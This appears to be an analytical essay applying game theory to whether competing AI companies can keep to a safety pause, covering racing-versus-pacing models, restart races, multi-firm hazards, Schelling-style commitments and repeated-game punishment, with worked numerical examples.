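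If firms notice a rival's stop only after a delay, they are in a war of attrition, because whoever stops first loses ground until the other notices. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. For this to happen in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units of time, while a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit on average. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount comparable to the average delay.

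Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that the other might be a type that never stops. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on the probability each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop:

| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Nobody ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together or race until disaster |
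| Above about 17% | Two willing firms probably stop; at 50%, the chance that they never do is at most 4.4% |

These thresholds are low because the example assumes a high rate of disaster from racing. If the rate is 0.55 per unit of time instead of 1, the formulas imply that nobody stops unless this probability is at least 44%.

Faster detection does not always help. If each firm puts the probability at 10%, the two can still stop together when the average detection delay is 2 units. At 1.25 units, neither ever stops, because the delay is short enough that each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. At 0.8 units, a firm can stop first without losing too much, because a willing rival will follow soon enough.

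Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent because rebuilding teams and infrastructure is costly. That assumption may fit a company that closes its frontier research, but not one that delays a training run by six weeks. They leave restarting to future work in this paper, but their model of reversible speeds in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows it.

### When a joint pause becomes a race to restart

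The chance to restart can turn a pause from a war of attrition into a preemption game. Steg and Thijssen contrast wars of attrition, in which it pays to move second, with preemption games, in which it pays to move first. Players tend to wait too long in the former and move too early in the latter. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds both problems in the timing of AI deployment. The advantage of being first can make firms release systems prematurely, but firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

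Two racing companies may each wait for the other to stop, and once both have paused, each may fear that the other will restart first. Suppose they agree to pause for 12 months. Each company's expected loss from accidents is 24 if they restart immediately, and it falls by 2 with every month of safety work, reaching zero at the end. Before subtracting this loss, restarting together is worth 6 to each company. If one restarts a month before the other, it gets 12 and its rival gets nothing, but both still bear the expected loss from accidents.

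After 11 months, the expected cost of accidents is down to 2. If the rival waits, a company gets 12 − 2 = 10 by restarting, compared with 6 by waiting. If the rival restarts, the company gets 6 − 2 = 4 by restarting too and −2 by staying paused. Both therefore restart a month early. Each can foresee this, so both prefer to restart after 10 months, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month until both restart on the first day. Each company then gets 6 − 24 = −18, whereas each would have got 6 by completing the pause.

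A company cannot escape the danger by letting its rival go first, so the danger does not prevent this. Tan finds the same effect in a preemption model of the race to AGI, where a worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy systems at an expected loss.

The pause can hold if a head start is worth less. Suppose the rival would notice a restart within days and follow, so that the first company to restart gets 7 and the second gets 5. Restarting a month early then gains a company 1 but adds 2 to its expected loss from accidents. Each company prefers to stay paused as long as it expects the other to do so, which makes every month of the pause an assurance game. If safety work becomes less productive over time, the pause can last until another month of that work is worth less than the head start.

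## Racing and pacing when developers choose their speed

In the race to restart, a company was either paused or racing, and one that restarted early kept its head start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh relaxes both assumptions. Its two firms can choose any speed, always see each other's capability and react immediately. Each cares only about its own profit, and the paper shows when that is enough to keep both at a safe speed.

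### How the model works

Each firm raises its capability, A, at a speed from 0 to 1. The safety threshold, the highest safe level of capability, rises at a constant speed g below 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the threshold, after which a disaster can happen at any moment, at a hazard rate λ. A constant hazard rate of 0.7, for example, means a chance of about 50% within one unit of time. The rate may jump at the threshold and may keep rising further beyond it. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

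Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where j is its rival, so its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so their only reason to slow down is the fear of losing future profits.

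In the racing profile, both firms always move at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm's speed depends on its position:

- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race forever, because waiting would cost too much.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
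- A firm that is ahead knows that the follower will race. It either waits for the follower, keeps racing, or races for a while and then waits.

The leader can benefit from waiting because only the more advanced firm creates risk. If a leader at the threshold slows to speed g, the risk stays at zero even while the follower races, since the follower is still below the threshold. The leader cannot stop the follower from catching up, but once they are level, both will pace, so the leader gives up its lead in return for a safe future. The follower also has a reason to hurry, because a slow follower would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

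### Three levels of risk

Theorem 1 establishes when each profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold, and no firm could gain by deviating from any position. The conditions depend on the effective hazard. If the hazard rate is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard is λ. If the rate rises with distance, the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising rate.

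- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the racing profile is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing forever.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both profiles are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

The cutoffs come from comparing the risk a firm avoids by slowing down with the profit growth it loses. If a firm slows alone from full speed (1) to g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. If both firms slow, the rival's slower progress offsets part of this loss, so profit growth falls by only (1 − g)(α − β). In the middle range, the danger is great enough to justify slowing together but not alone.

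With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If two firms are level at the threshold, pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.40 times its current profit rate to each firm, and racing together is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ) times that rate.

To see what the ability to change speed adds, suppose first that the two firms had to fix their speeds forever, at either 1 or 0.5. The model's formulas then imply the following payoffs, with the usual labels R for pacing together and P for racing together.

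| Hazard rate | T | R | P | S | Game if speeds are fixed forever | Equilibria if firms can change speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock | Only racing |
| 0.7 | 0.455 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.270 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.40 | 0.3125 | 0.238 | Assurance game | Only pacing |

At a hazard rate of 0.7, a firm would gain by racing forever while its rival kept pacing, for a payoff of 0.455. But the rival immediately sees the firm racing and can race too, which leaves both with 0.370. Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium, which it could not be in the one-shot game.

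At 0.3, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they face no dilemma. Neither would accept a promise of the form "we pace if you pace", even if both could trust it.

At 1.2, a leader would deviate from the racing profile by slowing down. Suppose it is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. Racing is worth 0.3125 per unit of its current profit, while pacing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 0.322, because the short safe period is worth more than the lead.

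The unit of time for these numbers is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20% a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. If progress affected profits five times as strongly, the cutoffs would be 25% and 50% a year. A fast-growing industry may therefore keep racing at risks where a mature one would stop. The model also requires r to exceed α − β, so it applies only to firms that discount the future faster than their joint profits would grow in a race.

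### Why a leader that slows alone can lose

In the middle range, a firm cannot move from the bad equilibrium to the good one just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard rate that is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to distance from it, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9. The other parameters are as above. The leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

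If the follower keeps racing after the firms draw level and the leader races too, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. If both firms had paced after drawing level, the slowdown would have been worth about 0.370 by the same formulas.

The leader loses 0.0052 if the slowdown fails and gains about 0.025 if it succeeds. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks the chance of joint pacing is above about 17%. This supports the kind of pause Irving defends, which a company starts alone and ends if its rivals do not follow. But the low threshold depends on a hazard close to the upper cutoff, a small lead and a leader that notices at once whether the follower has slowed.

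A leader with a larger lead gives up more by waiting. If the hazard rate is a constant 0.7, the formulas imply that a leader at the threshold waits only if its lead is below 0.098, meaning it earns at most about 34% more than its follower. At a hazard rate of 0.9, it waits if it earns no more than about 2.4 times as much as its follower. Above the upper cutoff of 1, it waits regardless of its lead.

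Firms that are already above the threshold remain in danger while they pause. At a hazard rate of 0.7, two firms that are level with each other pause only if they have overshot by less than 0.035, a gap that safety work closes in 0.07 units of time. If they have overshot by more, they race forever, even in the pacing profile. At a hazard rate of 1.2, the limit is 0.093. A pause commitment that takes effect too late may therefore fail even if the firms would have kept an earlier one.

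A leader above the threshold may also race a little further before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g = 0.9 and an effective hazard of 0.2018, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. The leader first extends its position, then stops while the follower and the threshold catch up. An outside observer could easily mistake the first stage for a refusal to cooperate.

### Faster safety work and more patient firms

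In Proposition 1, faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience all favor pacing. Each widens the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium or leaves it unchanged, and narrows the range for racing or leaves it unchanged.

Faster safety progress helps because developers give up less by pacing. At a constant hazard rate of 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium if g is 0.5. If g is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes an equilibrium too. If g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing is the only equilibrium.

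Much of this depends on the hazard rate jumping when a firm crosses the threshold. If the rate instead rises gradually from zero, faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms pull ahead of the threshold more slowly. Racing then remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even when safety work is almost as fast as development. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, the formulas imply that as g approaches 1, both profiles are equilibria when the hazard rate rises by between 2 and 4 per unit of distance past the threshold.

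Patience affects the cutoffs only if the hazard rate rises with distance, because a patient firm then gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. With a constant hazard rate, the cutoffs do not depend on r.

Stronger rivalry lets firms agree to pace at much lower levels of risk, because firms that take most of their gains from each other lose little by slowing down together. If β rises from 1 to 1.8 while α stays at 2 and g at 0.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The upper cutoff stays at 1 because a firm that slows alone loses as much as before.

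### Racing as a punishment

So far, each firm's speed has depended only on the current position. Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame perfect equilibria, in which firms can base their speed on the whole history of the race. One such strategy is a grim trigger, in which a firm paces until either firm stops pacing, then races forever.

Proposition 3 covers a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α. Two firms that both start at the threshold can then pace forever in equilibrium if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will reach. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival at these levels of risk, and it deters a breach because each firm prefers pacing to the race that would follow. If a firm would prefer a race at some later stage, for instance because a new market opens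 up there, the two cannot pace permanently.

Both firms can sometimes earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns racing while the other waits (Proposition 2). The hazard rate must be constant between the two cutoffs, and α must exceed r + λ, which means that a firm's own progress raises its profit faster than discounting and danger reduce that profit's value. The example with α = 2 and r = 3 doesn't meet the second condition. Where taking turns is possible, the firms can cooperate very successfully without being safe, since they accept a risk of disaster in exchange for faster growth.

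Theorem 2 covers all subgame perfect equilibria that start with the firms level at the threshold. Under its first part, the firms always race if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). The second condition limits the value of arrangements in which one firm goes first and the other gains later. In the example, this condition fails at a hazard rate of 0.3, because r + λ is 3.3 and the right-hand side is 5. Permanent pacing is still impossible there, but the theorem does not rule out every other form of cooperation.

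The second part puts an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, if r is greater than α and g is greater than 0.5. The proof first finds a payoff that each firm can secure by its own choices. A firm can always race, or it can pause and count on its rival to avoid disaster to protect the rival's own profits. A high risk of disaster lowers both firms' payoffs, so the risk in equilibrium cannot be high enough to leave them with less than they can secure.

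This bound is weak in many cases. If a firm can secure no more than its payoff from racing, the formulas allow as much risk as perpetual racing would create. With the example's payoffs and g raised to 0.9, this still holds at a constant hazard rate of 10, which is 50 times the upper cutoff. The equilibrium in which firms pace is therefore much safer than the bound guarantees.

### More than two firms

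Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a model with any number of AI companies, each choosing what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A company that reaches a very advanced system earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. Each company keeps the whole advantage of arriving early but counts only its own losses from the risk it adds.

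Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. In an illustrative calibration, the reduction has to be 5.0 percentage points with two companies, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. If a rule bound all of them equally, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. As the number of companies grows from two to four, their research shares rise from 11% to 50% and then to the maximum of 95%. This result assumes that an additional company leaves total risk unchanged if all choose the same speed. If each new company adds its own risk instead, research shares can fall, but in Gan's examples total risk still rises.

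The number of companies also affects how rivals respond to restraint. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, this is true of small changes between two equal companies. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without winning it, and speed up otherwise. With four, the threshold is eight times.

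Gan finds that if one of three companies cuts its research share from 50% to almost nothing, the others cut theirs to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut as the first, it would fall to 6%. The companies in this model set their research shares only once, so none of them can later reward restraint or punish a breach. The figures therefore describe an unconditional promise better than a conditional one.

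ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind gives a rough idea of how long two leading American companies could pace without them. Suppose the leaders are at the threshold, safety work raises it at half the speed of racing, and an outsider is 6.5 months of full-speed progress behind. If the outsider keeps racing, it reaches the threshold after 13 months, and after that the two leaders cannot keep the frontier safe by themselves.

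But an outsider that relies on following the leaders may slow down when they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can always move at full speed. If it could move only at speed 0.75 behind a leader that paces at 0.5, then in the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, slowing alone until the follower catches up would be worth about 0.357 to the leader instead of 0.3396. Racing is worth only 0.3448, so the leader would slow down even if it expected a race afterward.

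### Safety, risk and profits outside the model

The model assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed in a race as in a pause, but real companies decide how much to spend on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that developers shift resources from safety to speed when they have more competitors. Gan's model allows more capable systems to change how productive safety research is. If safety researchers need the newest systems to make progress, a full pause could also slow the threshold's rise, and two firms that had overshot it would wait longer than they would if it kept rising at the same speed.

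Gan also finds that companies offset part of any improvement in safety by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the companies raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety work can end a race because there is a speed at which the companies face no risk. In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the risk only gradually, and companies gain less from slowing down once the danger is smaller.

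Both firms also know the hazard rate and where the threshold lies. In the example, the upper cutoff is only twice the lower one, so a modest error could lead a firm to expect the wrong equilibrium. Gan considers catastrophe probabilities from 25% to 75% for development at full speed. Uncertain firms may also wait to learn from each other's experience, as in Choi and colleagues' deployment model. The firms can see each other's progress, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when Fudenberg and Koh make that progress temporarily unobservable.

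The economist Jason Furman gives some support to the model's steady flow of profit. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he argues that the race has no finish line and that customers can switch easily between AI companies. He also thinks most users may increasingly manage with models well short of the best. That would make α small and pacing easier. But he makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may be of no use. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. On Furman's view, α would be larger for states, and they would race at higher levels of risk.

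The firms' payoffs leave out everyone else's losses. At a constant hazard rate of 0.3, two racing firms have a 26% chance of causing a disaster within one unit of time and a 95% chance within ten. They race anyway because they discount the distant future heavily and lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

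In this example, if each firm also lost K in a disaster, on top of its profits, racing together would be worth about 0.435 − 0.091K. Pacing together would become more attractive once K exceeded 0.38, which is nearly the firm's entire value of 0.40. Liability law could hardly impose such a loss on a firm that the disaster has already ruined. The loss would have to come from something the firm's owners or managers care about besides profit, such as their own survival.

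## Promises and threats that rivals can believe

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's threat to race deters its rival because racing is the firm's best reply if the rival races. Many promises and threats are harder to believe because their makers would do better not to carry them out when the time comes. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can still get others to believe them.

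One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer can't convince him just by saying he won't go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

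The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't cancel it. If the seller can find the third party and pay him to release the buyer, the bargaining starts again.

The buyer's bet commits him to an action regardless of how the seller responds, whereas promises and threats are conditional on what the other side does. In his lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if an opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent complies.

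### The two halves of "we pause if you pause"

A company that says "we pause if you pause" promises to pause if its rival does and, at least by implication, threatens to race if its rival races. It needs both the promise and the threat, because in the prisoner's dilemma worked out earlier, a rival that faces only one of them does better by racing. If the rival faces only the threat, it expects the company to race regardless, so it gets 3.6 by pausing and 8 by racing. If it faces only the promise, it expects the company to pause regardless, so it gets 10 by pausing and 14.4 by racing.

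The promise is credible only if R is at least T. Otherwise, the company would race once its rival had paused. The threat is credible only if P is at least S. Otherwise, the company would pause even if its rival was racing. Each of the four cases in the earlier table gives a different result.

| Game | Promise to pause (R against T) | Threat to race (P against S) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Not credible (10 against 14.4) | Credible (8 against 3.6) |
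| Assurance game | Credible (10 against 9.6) | Credible (5 against 2.4) |
| Chicken | Not credible (10 against 11.2) | Not credible (2 against 2.8) |
| Pausing is dominant | Credible (10 against 9.6) | Not credible (2 against 2.4) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company's promise to pause if its rival pauses isn't credible, because the company does better by racing whatever the rival does. Its threat to race if the rival races is credible for the same reason. Schelling would call that a warning, because he reserved the word "threat" for something its maker would rather not do. If pausing is instead the best choice for each company whatever the other does, the threat to race isn't credible, but the rival pauses without it.

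A large enough penalty for breaking a commitment can change these results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise needs a penalty of more than 4.4 (T minus R). In chicken, the promise needs more than 1.2 and the threat more than 0.8. Enforcing the threat would mean punishing a company for failing to race, which no court or regulator is likely to do. The company would therefore need some other support for its threat, such as a reputation for always carrying threats out.

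Schelling and Slantchev both point out that a threat doesn't have to hurt its target more than its maker. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company's payoff is 2 lower in a race than in a joint pause, but the threat to race still works, provided the rival also believes the promise to pause.

Rivals may also trust a commitment more than the payoffs justify. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which concerns commitments between states, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe its maker will uphold. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may believe a commitment even when keeping it would not be rational. A company might trust a competitor whose leaders it knows well, even though the payoffs in the table imply that it should not.

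### Which company moves first

In the assurance game, the promise to pause if rivals pause and the threat to continue if they don't are both credible, so the companies only need to expect the same thing of each other. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that a leader whom both players recognize can move them from the bad equilibrium to the good one by focusing their attention on it.

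An announcement by one of the companies is weaker evidence. A company that plans to race also gains if its rival pauses (9.6 instead of 5 in the earlier example), so it has a reason to announce a pause even if it doesn't mean it. Stopping where the rival can see it is more convincing, because stopping means giving something up.

Suppose one company pauses first and its rival sees this before choosing. In the assurance game, the rival gets 10 by pausing too and 9.6 by racing, so it pauses. The first company can foresee this, so it expects 10 from pausing first, compared with 5 from a joint race. When both had to choose at once, each needed to be about 87% sure that the other would pause. Now the first company only has to be right about its rival's payoffs, although the rival gains just 0.4 by pausing rather than racing, so a small error in estimating them could make the prediction wrong.

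A company that can restart loses much less from such an error. Suppose the payoffs accrue evenly over a year, and the company gives its rival six weeks to follow. If the rival keeps racing, the company loses about 0.3 before it resumes. If the rival stops at the end of the six weeks, the company gains about 4.4 over the rest of the year. Going first is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above about 7%. This assumes that six weeks of lost ground do no lasting damage. The option to restart does not weaken the joint pause here, because neither company would want to restart once both had stopped.

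If one company pauses first in the prisoner's dilemma, its rival races, because racing gives the rival a payoff of 14.4 and pausing gives it 10. The first company would then get 3.6, less than the 8 it could get by racing, so it does not pause. In chicken, a company that pauses first gets 2.8. It gets 11.2 if it instead commits itself to racing, for example by signing non-cancellable contracts for computing power, because its rival then prefers to pause.

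The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma changes if a company can bind itself to match whatever its rival does. The rival then gets 10 by pausing and 8 by racing, so it pauses. The company also gets 10, compared with 8 if it could not bind itself. Schelling likewise argued that in a game of this kind, one player can safely move first if the other can commit itself not to cheat. If they have to move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

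The rival does not have to be certain that the company will keep its word. If the rival cannot reverse its pause, it gets 10 when the company matches it and 3.6 when the company cheats, so pausing is better than a joint race if the rival puts the chance of being matched above about 69%. If the rival can reverse its pause, it could get 14.4 by restarting after the company has stopped. Both companies then have to bind themselves, unless each can see a restart and respond immediately.

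In chicken, a binding offer to match would also persuade the rival to pause, since the rival would get 10 by pausing and 2 by racing. But a company that can bind itself would rather commit to racing, which gets it 11.2. If both companies do this before either learns of the other's commitment, each gets 2. The ability to make binding commitments therefore makes restraint more likely in the prisoner's dilemma but may make it less likely in chicken.

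Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a real pause would require major AI companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). A prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous choices requires these conditions, but an assurance game requires less, since one company could stop first and wait for the others.

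Since then, each of the two leading American companies has made a reversible move on its own. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on models intended for deployment. Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. Each company attributed its pause to the state of its own safeguards and did not tie it to a rival's actions, so neither is a clean test of whether rivals follow.

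### Ways to make a promise credible

A company can make its commitment more believable by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has to protect its reputation in later accidents. UA.News reports that Dario Amodei, in his November essay, proposed a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The regulator would not profit from the release, so rivals would have less reason to expect it to give in to commercial temptation.

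Giving a regulator the power to ban releases would cover only part of a pause, since a company could still train its next model. It would also shift the bargaining to the regulator. Developers would try to persuade the regulator to let them release, and a promise that depends on the ban would hold only as long as the regulator resisted them.

Another method is to divide a large exchange into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks the whole million. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither ever risks more than one small contribution, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

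If the joint pause in the prisoner's dilemma were divided into ten equal steps, a company whose rival cheated on the first step would lose 0.44 instead of 4.4. The rival would gain 0.44 but give up nine more steps of cooperation, worth 0.2 each. With two steps left after the current one, however, a cheater would gain 0.44 and give up only 0.4. Companies that foresee cheating near the end have less reason to cooperate earlier, as in the race to restart after a 12-month pause. Small steps work better if the companies don't know which one will be the last.

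AI companies took a step of this sort in September 2026. Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic would have lost little if OpenAI had refused. The evaluators could make a later, larger step easier to check, though they do not slow any developer down.

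Threats can also be carried out in small steps. Schelling advises against waiting for some critical point and then retaliating all at once, because the other side may doubt that the threat will be carried out. A company that has paused could say that it will restart one project for every month its rival keeps training. The company loses little by carrying out the first small threat, and doing so makes the next one easier to believe. Some actions can't be split up this way. For example, a developer can't publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) gradually or take them back afterward.

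A company can also stake its reputation on a promise to pause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. If recruits come to Anthropic because it keeps its safety promises, it could lose some of them by breaking a promise to pause. But thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in, and if so, the company has less to lose than it seems.

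Reputation can support a promise only if outsiders know both what the company promised and what it did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. It accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But the prospectus is evidence of a decision already made, and does not oblige the company to stay paused.

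Patell and Guest, writing about a state that might gain overwhelming power from AI, describe two further weaknesses of staking reputation. The gain from breaking a promise may grow until it exceeds any reputational loss, and the people who made the promise may leave or change their aims. Both problems also apply to companies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reputational loss of 5 is enough to keep a company from racing past a paused rival. If the value of racing alone rises from 16 to 20, then T, which allows for the 10% risk of catastrophe, rises from 14.4 to 18, and the loss would have to exceed 8.

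### What a binding pause costs

A company that could never resume development might regret it even if it had been right to pause, because a third developer might overtake it and its rival, or safety researchers might need a more capable model to finish their work. Schelling said that a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. A company that secretly and irrevocably decided to pause would have all the disadvantages of commitment and no influence over its rivals.

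How much flexibility a company should give up depends on the game. In the assurance game, a reversible pause is enough to get a rival to pause too, so making the pause binding adds nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, making it binding raises the company's payoff from 8 to 10. If there is a 10% chance of an emergency in which the company badly needs to resume, a binding pause is worthwhile only if being unable to resume would lower its payoff by less than 20.

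Exceptions can reduce this drawback, but they also weaken the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that cannot undo its own pause will tolerate up to about a 31% chance that the company uses an exception to race past it. Schelling recommends leaving as little as possible to judgment and tying commitments to visible acts instead of intentions. A rival can more easily assess an exception for an emergency confirmed by an outside evaluator than one that depends on the company's own opinion. Anthropic's delay is of the second kind because, according to Tech Trenches, the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume.

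A developer can also make restarting harder without making it impossible. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to safety, security and monitoring during its delay, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. It could move them back, but that would take time and people outside the company might notice. Smaller-scale research continued, however, and Amodei said it would make up for some of the delay. A rival deciding whether to match the pause would have to consider how much of Anthropic's progress had stopped.

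## Repeated dealings and the cost of breaking a promise

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company that races while its rival pauses gains only once if the rival then races in every later round. If the two companies expect to keep facing each other, the threat of that response can make a promise to pause credible without a court or regulator to enforce it.

### When later rounds can enforce a pause

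Suppose the payoffs are the same as before (T = 14.4, R = 10, P = 8, S = 3.6) and each round lasts one generation of models. Both companies follow a grim trigger strategy, meaning they pause until either one races, then race forever. A company that breaks the pause gains 4.4 in that round (T − R) and loses 2 in every later round (R − P).

How much the later losses matter depends on the company's weight on the future, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. The losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain if

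δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 4.4 / 6.4 = 0.69, approximately.

If a round takes six months, a company that discounts its profits at 10% a year has a weight of about 0.95, so ordinary commercial impatience is no obstacle. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. At that weight, three rounds of racing reduce the cheater's payoff by 5.4, which is enough to deter cheating, but two rounds reduce it by only 3.7, which isn't. A short punishment is safer if companies sometimes mistake innocent work for cheating, because under a grim trigger one mistake starts a permanent race.

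But the race may not last long enough. Suppose it has a fixed chance of ending after each round, with no further payoffs for anyone. At a 10% chance, the weight of 0.95 shrinks to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The weight falls below 0.69 once the chance exceeds about 28%. At that chance, the race lasts 3.6 rounds on average, or less than two years.

### Whether superintelligence ends the game

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a February 2026 essay mainly about states, centers on whether rivals can punish a developer that breaks a pause. It argues that every proposal for a coordinated pause relies on the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a game without a fixed end. Nuclear deterrence works, it says, because retaliation follows an attack. But rivals could not catch up with the first developer to reach a capability level at which its advantage reinforces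 itself, so they could not punish it.

The essay overstates what the theorem requires when it says that the game must have a positive probability of continuing forever. With a 5% chance of ending after each round, the game is certain to end eventually, yet the weight is still 0.90 and the grim trigger works. The essay's better point is that a developer would choose this particular ending and profit from it.

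Suppose a company that races past a paused rival has some chance of winning for good within one round. If it wins, it gets 16 in every later round. If it doesn't, both race from then on. At a weight of 0.95, a permanent joint pause is worth 200, and cheating is worth 166.4 plus 152 times the chance of winning, so the pause holds if that chance is below about 22%. If winning brings 160 a round instead of 16, the limit drops to 1.2%. The objection is strong if the prize is enormous and a single round of cheating has a real chance of securing it.

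Such a quick win is unlikely when the decisive capability is still far off. If a cheater needs five rounds of racing to reach it and its rival notices after one, the rival can resume with four rounds to go. Under a pause, unlike pacing, companies that stop five rounds short also stay five rounds short unless something else changes. The essay argues that growing computing power and new entrants would make the remaining distance easier to cover, and that secret work would look like ordinary research until it was too late. A pause agreed early, with limits on computing power, is less exposed to this objection than one agreed at the last moment.

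A catastrophe can also end the game. One commenter on the essay objected that cheating may not be tempting if the cheater is likely to lose control of its system and be destroyed with everyone else. The essay's author conceded that the model assumes winning has a positive value, and that winning becomes a lottery if the winner may be destroyed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the risk of catastrophe is 10% when one company races and 20% when both do, but so far a catastrophe has affected only one round's payoffs. If it also eliminates all later payoffs, the weight on future payoffs needed for a grim trigger to work falls from 0.69 to about 0.52, because a company that starts a race also endangers its own future.

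The essay's second argument does not depend on repetition. It is that a developer that can't estimate how likely its rival is to cheat should minimize its largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what it gets and the best it could have got. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the status quo 10, losing to a secret cheater 0 and being caught cheating −50. The largest regret is then 100 for pausing and 60 for racing, so racing minimizes regret. But if racing could cause a catastrophe worth −200 that a joint pause would have prevented, the largest regret for racing rises to 210, and pausing becomes the better choice under this rule.

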